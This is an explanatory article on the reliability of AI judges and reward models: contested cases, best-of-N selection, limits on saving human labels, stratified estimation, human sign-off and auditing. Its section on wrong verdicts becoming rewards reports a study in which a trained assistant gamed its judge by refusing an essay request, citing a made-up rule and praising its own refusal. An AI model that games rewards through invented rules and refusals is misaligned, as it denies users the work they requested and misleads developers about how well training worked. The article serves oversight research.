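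A debate could still show that a case is a matter of taste. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who successfully argues that a question has no clear answer. Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska makes up for in the person's eyes. If he can't, the judge has a reason to record a split or abstain. Even when a case is a matter of taste, evidence can settle factual disputes, such as whether the longer necklace answer contains a mistake.

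When raters disagree because their tastes differ, using a debate to force a winner would be worse than leaving the disagreement alone. If ten such raters all read the same persuasive debate, more of them might choose the same answer, but the resulting label would be a less accurate record of what people want than their original, divided votes.

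## What this means for benchmarks and for human oversight

Developers usually choose a judge by its average accuracy on a benchmark, but a judge can have a high average and still do badly on contested cases. For example, a judge might be right on 87.8% of ordinary cases, which make up nine tenths of the benchmark, and on 60% of the contested tenth. Its overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 87.8 + 0.1 × 60 = 85%, and would still be 84% if it guessed at random on the contested cases. If the reward model handles the ordinary cases and the judge gets only the contested ones, a developer who expected 15 wrong verdicts in a hundred will get 40.

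Testing only on disputed cases misleads in the other direction. The same judge would score 60%, and a developer might then reject it for a job in which most cases are ordinary. Both figures are needed because they can't be recovered from the average. With both, a developer can calculate the average for a new mix of cases from the share that are disputed.

### Choosing the best of four answers

Many systems generate several answers to a prompt and use a judge to pick one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as such a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with the dataset's reference scores. Many of the choices were close because the four answers came from similar models, though the prompts were not selected for disagreement between reward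 models.

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, because some prompts tend to get poor answers from every model. A judge that recognizes those prompts will have a respectable overall correlation, but recognizing them doesn't help it choose among four answers to one prompt.

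Landesberg measured the value of a judge's choices by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74 and a perfect one gets 0.90. A judge whose picks averaged 0.775 would recover about 21% of the difference. GPT-5 recovered 21.0% and picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

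Adding easy cases made the same judge look much better. When Landesberg included a deliberately bad fifth answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. The judge was no better at telling the four similar answers apart. When it scored two of them differently, it ranked them correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 98.2% for pairs that included the bad answer.

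Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs tied. On 7,000 pairs, asking it which answer was better, instead of having it score each one separately, reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, it chose correctly 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66.3% for the smallest differences in quality to 94.1% for the largest.

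Direct comparison can work less well than scoring each answer separately. In small tests with four answers, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% when it compared all six possible pairs and 26.2% when it scored each answer once. For GPT-5, the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%. Both GPT-5 figures are much higher than in the main test, so recovery must depend heavily on the setup. A better judge also helps. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4%. A developer therefore has to test the judge on the choice it will make in use, with answers as similar to each other as the real ones.

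### Close contests between strong models

When a benchmark compares a strong model with a weak one, many of their answers clearly differ in quality. Two strong models will both answer the easy prompts well, so the result depends on the few prompts where one of them fails, and those failures are often hard to see.

Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 860 and both are wrong on 40. Only A is right on 60, and only B is right on 40, so A should win by 20. If the judge is 60% accurate on the 100 questions that only one model got right, it will give A 52 of them and B 48 on average, which shrinks A's lead from 20 to 4. Even if the judge's errors are independent, it will put B ahead on those questions about 30% of the time. The other 900 questions may distort the result more. If the judge decides those by style and picks B 52% of the time, B gains a lead of 36 there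 and wins the benchmark.

Feng and colleagues found that real judges have more trouble as the answers get closer. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of how well AI judges rate the relevance of search results, reports the same trend. Swapping the order of two results changed or blurred the verdict in roughly 24% to 45% of comparisons, more often when the results were closer in relevance. The judges' stated confidence was nearly the same whether they were right or wrong.

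Errors on close pairs matter less for a leaderboard that covers a wide range of models. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) simulated judges that agreed with people equally often but made their errors in different places. The errors damaged the rankings most when they fell on pairs of models far apart in quality. A judge that decides close pairs by length may still put most models in roughly the right order, but its choice between the top two is very unreliable.

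Changing the judge can also change how systems rank. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges compare answers from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, each with one human vote. They compared each judge's ranking with the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna, which ordered 15 of the 36 possible pairs of systems differently from the voters. Larger judges did not match the human ranking better, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.67.

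Repeating the comparison with a judge from another company was a weak check. The human votes clearly favored one system in 23 of the 33 pairs that Han and Kim compared directly. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on the same 22, so combining them changed nothing. Requiring agreement with Luna removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions but left a conclusion for only eight pairs. A developer without human votes couldn't tell whether a second judge was adding nothing or removing errors. The 22 out of 23 also excludes the ten pairs on which the voters had no clear favorite, where a reliable judge matters most for a leaderboard.

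### How many human labels a judge can save

Evaluators usually correct a biased judge's scores with a small set of human labels. If the judge gives a model 80% on 10,000 answers, and people check 500 of them and find the judge's score 5 points too high, the corrected score is 75%. This removes the bias, but the corrected score is only as certain as the 5-point estimate, whose precision depends on how many answers people check.

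Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many human labels this can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. However many answers the judge labels, it can make a random sample of human labels worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many. When the judge agrees with the correct verdicts no more often than the model under test answers correctly, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels.

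For example, if a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge is also right about 90% of those answers, there are 100 wrong answers and 100 wrong verdicts. Even if the judge catches every wrong answer, its 100 wrong verdicts are then all rejections of good answers, so half of its rejections are mistakes. In that case ρ² is 0.44, so a developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs about 560.

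High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is only reliable if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. This is a worst case, but leading models often differ by only a few points.

In tests on MT-Bench and MMLU (a set of multiple-choice questions), judges that gave right-or-wrong verdicts never cut the number of labels needed by more than half, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The reduction can be larger if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The limit also applies to human crowd workers whose majority verdict is less accurate than the model they are judging.

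In July 2026, Arena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, began publishing automatic scores for new models while human votes accumulate. Arena describes these scores as calibrated, but a judge can replace the fewest human votes when the model it scores is better than the judge, as a new model may well be. Arena also found that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

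The formula also implies that a judge saves few human labels on contested cases. If a model wins half of its comparisons and the judge's errors favor neither side, ρ is twice the judge's accuracy minus one. On the ordinary cases in the first example, where accuracy is 87.8%, the judge could save up to 57% of the human labels. This is more than half because the judge's accuracy is well above the model's 50% win rate. On the contested cases, where accuracy is 60%, the judge could save up to 4%.

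### Letting the judge's error vary

An estimate can account for differences in the judge's reliability by dividing the cases into groups, or strata, and treating the judge's verdicts differently in each. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) gives the verdicts a separate weight in each stratum. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), Shen, Balashankar and colleagues group cases by the judge's confidence. For each group, they estimate how often the judge catches a failure and how often it raises a false alarm, using the human labels to rule out implausible rates. Their method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when there were few human labels.

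A simpler method does nearly as well in many cases. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers into ten groups by the judge's score, had people label a random sample from each, and weighted each group's average human label by its size:

$$\hat\theta=\sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar y_h$$

Here N_h is the number of answers in group h, N is the total, and ȳ_h is the average human label in that group's sample. The judge is used only to group the answers, so its bias does not affect the result. After this grouping, the best linear correction using the judge's scores reduced the squared error by only another 1–5%.

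Sampling some groups more heavily can help further. In theory, the best number of labels for a group is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its human labels. Nobody knows that standard deviation in advance, and estimating it from the judge's confidence can backfire. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the judge rated the answers in its top group as almost certainly supported by their sources, so this method cut the group's share from 25 labels to five. People found only 77% of those answers supported, and the squared error of the overall estimate rose by 72%. In another test, the same method halved the error. A developer who wants extra labels for contested cases should therefore also keep a good number for cases where the judge is confident.

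### When wrong verdicts become rewards

A wrong verdict distorts the score in a benchmark, but it changes the model itself when used in training. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many prompts, but repeated ones add up. If a judge approves 70% of sound answers and 80% of answers that cite an invented source, training rewards inventing sources, and the assistant will learn to do it more often. As it does, the judge's accuracy falls below what the developer measured before training.

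The best evidence comes from a different team's paper, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The team treated the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They then used the judges to train three small assistants and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results.

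When assistants were trained with judges that didn't reason, their training rewards rose nearly to the maximum, but their gold-standard scores eventually fell. Using a larger judge only delayed the decline. The judges' accuracy, measured beforehand, did not predict this difference between training with and without reasoning judges. The largest judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly more than a much smaller judge with reasoning did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.878 against 0.859), yet only assistants trained with the reasoning judge kept improving by the gold standard.

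Much of that improvement was false. The researchers read 100 answers from one assistant and found the same trick throughout. For example, when asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, the assistant refused, citing a made-up rule against writing essays. It then marked the end of its answer, praised the refusal and wrote out the rule. GPT-OSS-120B gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers added instructions aimed at this trick.

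The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing section of a newer version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the assistant, which had only 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A developer relying on that benchmark would have concluded that the training had worked very well.

In this study the judge scored every answer, while a router would send it only some of them. The other two assistants did not do as well on Arena-Hard, and this trick may not work on newer judges. But routing could add its own problem, because reward models may confidently give a bad answer a low score but be unsure about a stranger version of it, which the router would then send to the judge. If the judge is easier to fool than the reward models, training will favor the stranger version. This is a conjecture, but a developer could test it cheaply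 by tracking whether the share of routed answers grows during training and whether people still agree with the judge's verdicts on them. Discarding doubtful verdicts would remove some of the false rewards, though it distorts the training data in other ways.

### What a human sign-off is worth

Many plans for overseeing AI have a person approve the cases that an automatic system flags as doubtful. This corrects only the errors that the system flags and the person then catches. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, human review of every sentence where the AI's judgment was uncertain removed only about one error in eight.

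A reviewer's approval is also less reliable on a flagged case than on an ordinary one. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged actions are harmful, and the reviewer approves 80% of the safe ones and 40% of the harmful ones. The reviewer is right 72% of the time, about as often as the people in Jain and colleagues' study. They approve 48 safe actions and 16 harmful ones, so a quarter of the approved actions are harmful. If 8% of the unflagged actions are harmful, an approved action is about three times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one that nobody reviewed. The review was still worthwhile because it stopped 24 harmful actions, but anyone who read in the record that a person had approved every flagged action taken would think those actions were far safer than they were.

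The reviewer may do worse than this if the AI's answers have been optimized for approval, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, or if the reviewer sees the AI's own verdict and defers to it.

The flags may also miss the errors that matter most. The benefit of checking a case is the chance that the system is wrong multiplied by the size of the mistake, and uncertainty mainly tracks the chance of error. Landesberg simulated a perfect reviewer who could correct the judge's choice on a quarter of the prompts. Sending the reviewer the prompts where the judge's top two scores were closest gave an average quality of 0.796, compared with 0.795 for prompts chosen at random and 0.834 for the best possible selection. The judge was wrong less often when the margin was large, but its mistakes there tended to be bigger, so the two effects canceled out. The judge's top scores were also nearly always tied,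 so the margin carried little information.

Asking the judge for a range of plausible scores worked better. On 500 prompts, sending the reviewer those with the widest ranges captured 26% of the possible gain, while sending those with small margins captured 5%. Even the better method misses most of the benefit of human review, so reviewers should also see some unflagged cases, particularly those where a mistake would be serious.

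### An audit

A developer can measure how reliable a judge is on contested cases with a few hundred human labels. The developer first runs the actual routing rule on recent outputs, then draws one random sample from the cases sent to the judge and another from those left with the reward model. If a tenth of cases are contested, a single random sample of all cases would need 3,600 cases to include 360 contested ones.

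Next, people label both samples without seeing the reward model's or the judge's verdicts, or knowing which sample a case came from. Several people should label each case, so the developer can report cases where they disagree separately instead of counting them as errors. If human disagreement helped select the cases, different people have to label them. He and colleagues use separate groups of raters for these two jobs to keep the comparison fair.

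The reward model and the judge then both give verdicts on every case in both samples, including those that only one of them would normally decide. The number of cases needed depends on how often these verdicts differ. For a test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ in accuracy, the approximate number is

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{d}{\delta^2} = 7.84\,\frac{d}{\delta^2}$$

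where d is the share of cases on which the two verdicts differ. To detect a difference of 10 points, δ is 0.1. If the reward model is right on 60% of contested cases and the judge on 70%, with independent errors, their verdicts differ on 46% of cases and the developer needs about 360. If they mostly make the same errors and differ on only 14%, about 110 are enough. The developer can measure d before anyone labels anything.

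Faulty labels increase the number of cases a benchmark needs. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a true difference of 10 points appears as 8, and the number of cases needed to detect it rises from 360 to about 560.

When there are only two possible verdicts, the cases where the reward model and the judge disagree are enough to measure the difference in their accuracy, but labeling only those cases would hide the errors they share. To measure this overlap, the developer compares the share of cases that both get wrong with the share expected if their errors were independent, which is the product of their error rates. Han and Kim did this with three judges and found that all three disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of contests, compared with an expected 3.5%. Because each contest had only one voter, they couldn't tell how much of this was shared bias and how much came from unusual votes.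 This is another reason to have several people label each case.

The results might look like this invented example, in which a tenth of all cases are contested:

| | Contested cases | Ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model right | 60% | 93% |
| Judge right | 70% | 92% |
| Both wrong | 20% | 4% |
| Both wrong, if independent | 12% | 0.6% |

The judge is worth using on the contested cases, where it is 10 percentage points more accurate, but not on the ordinary ones. Sending only the contested cases to the judge raises overall accuracy from 89.7% to 90.7%. The two verdicts agree on 70% of the contested cases, but when they agree, both are wrong 29% of the time, compared with about 4% on the ordinary cases. Agreement on a contested case is therefore no reason to skip human review.

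These figures hold only for the outputs the developer sampled. If the judge's verdicts are used in training, the developer should repeat the audit on fresh outputs as training goes on, because the first samples can't include tricks the assistant hasn't learned yet.
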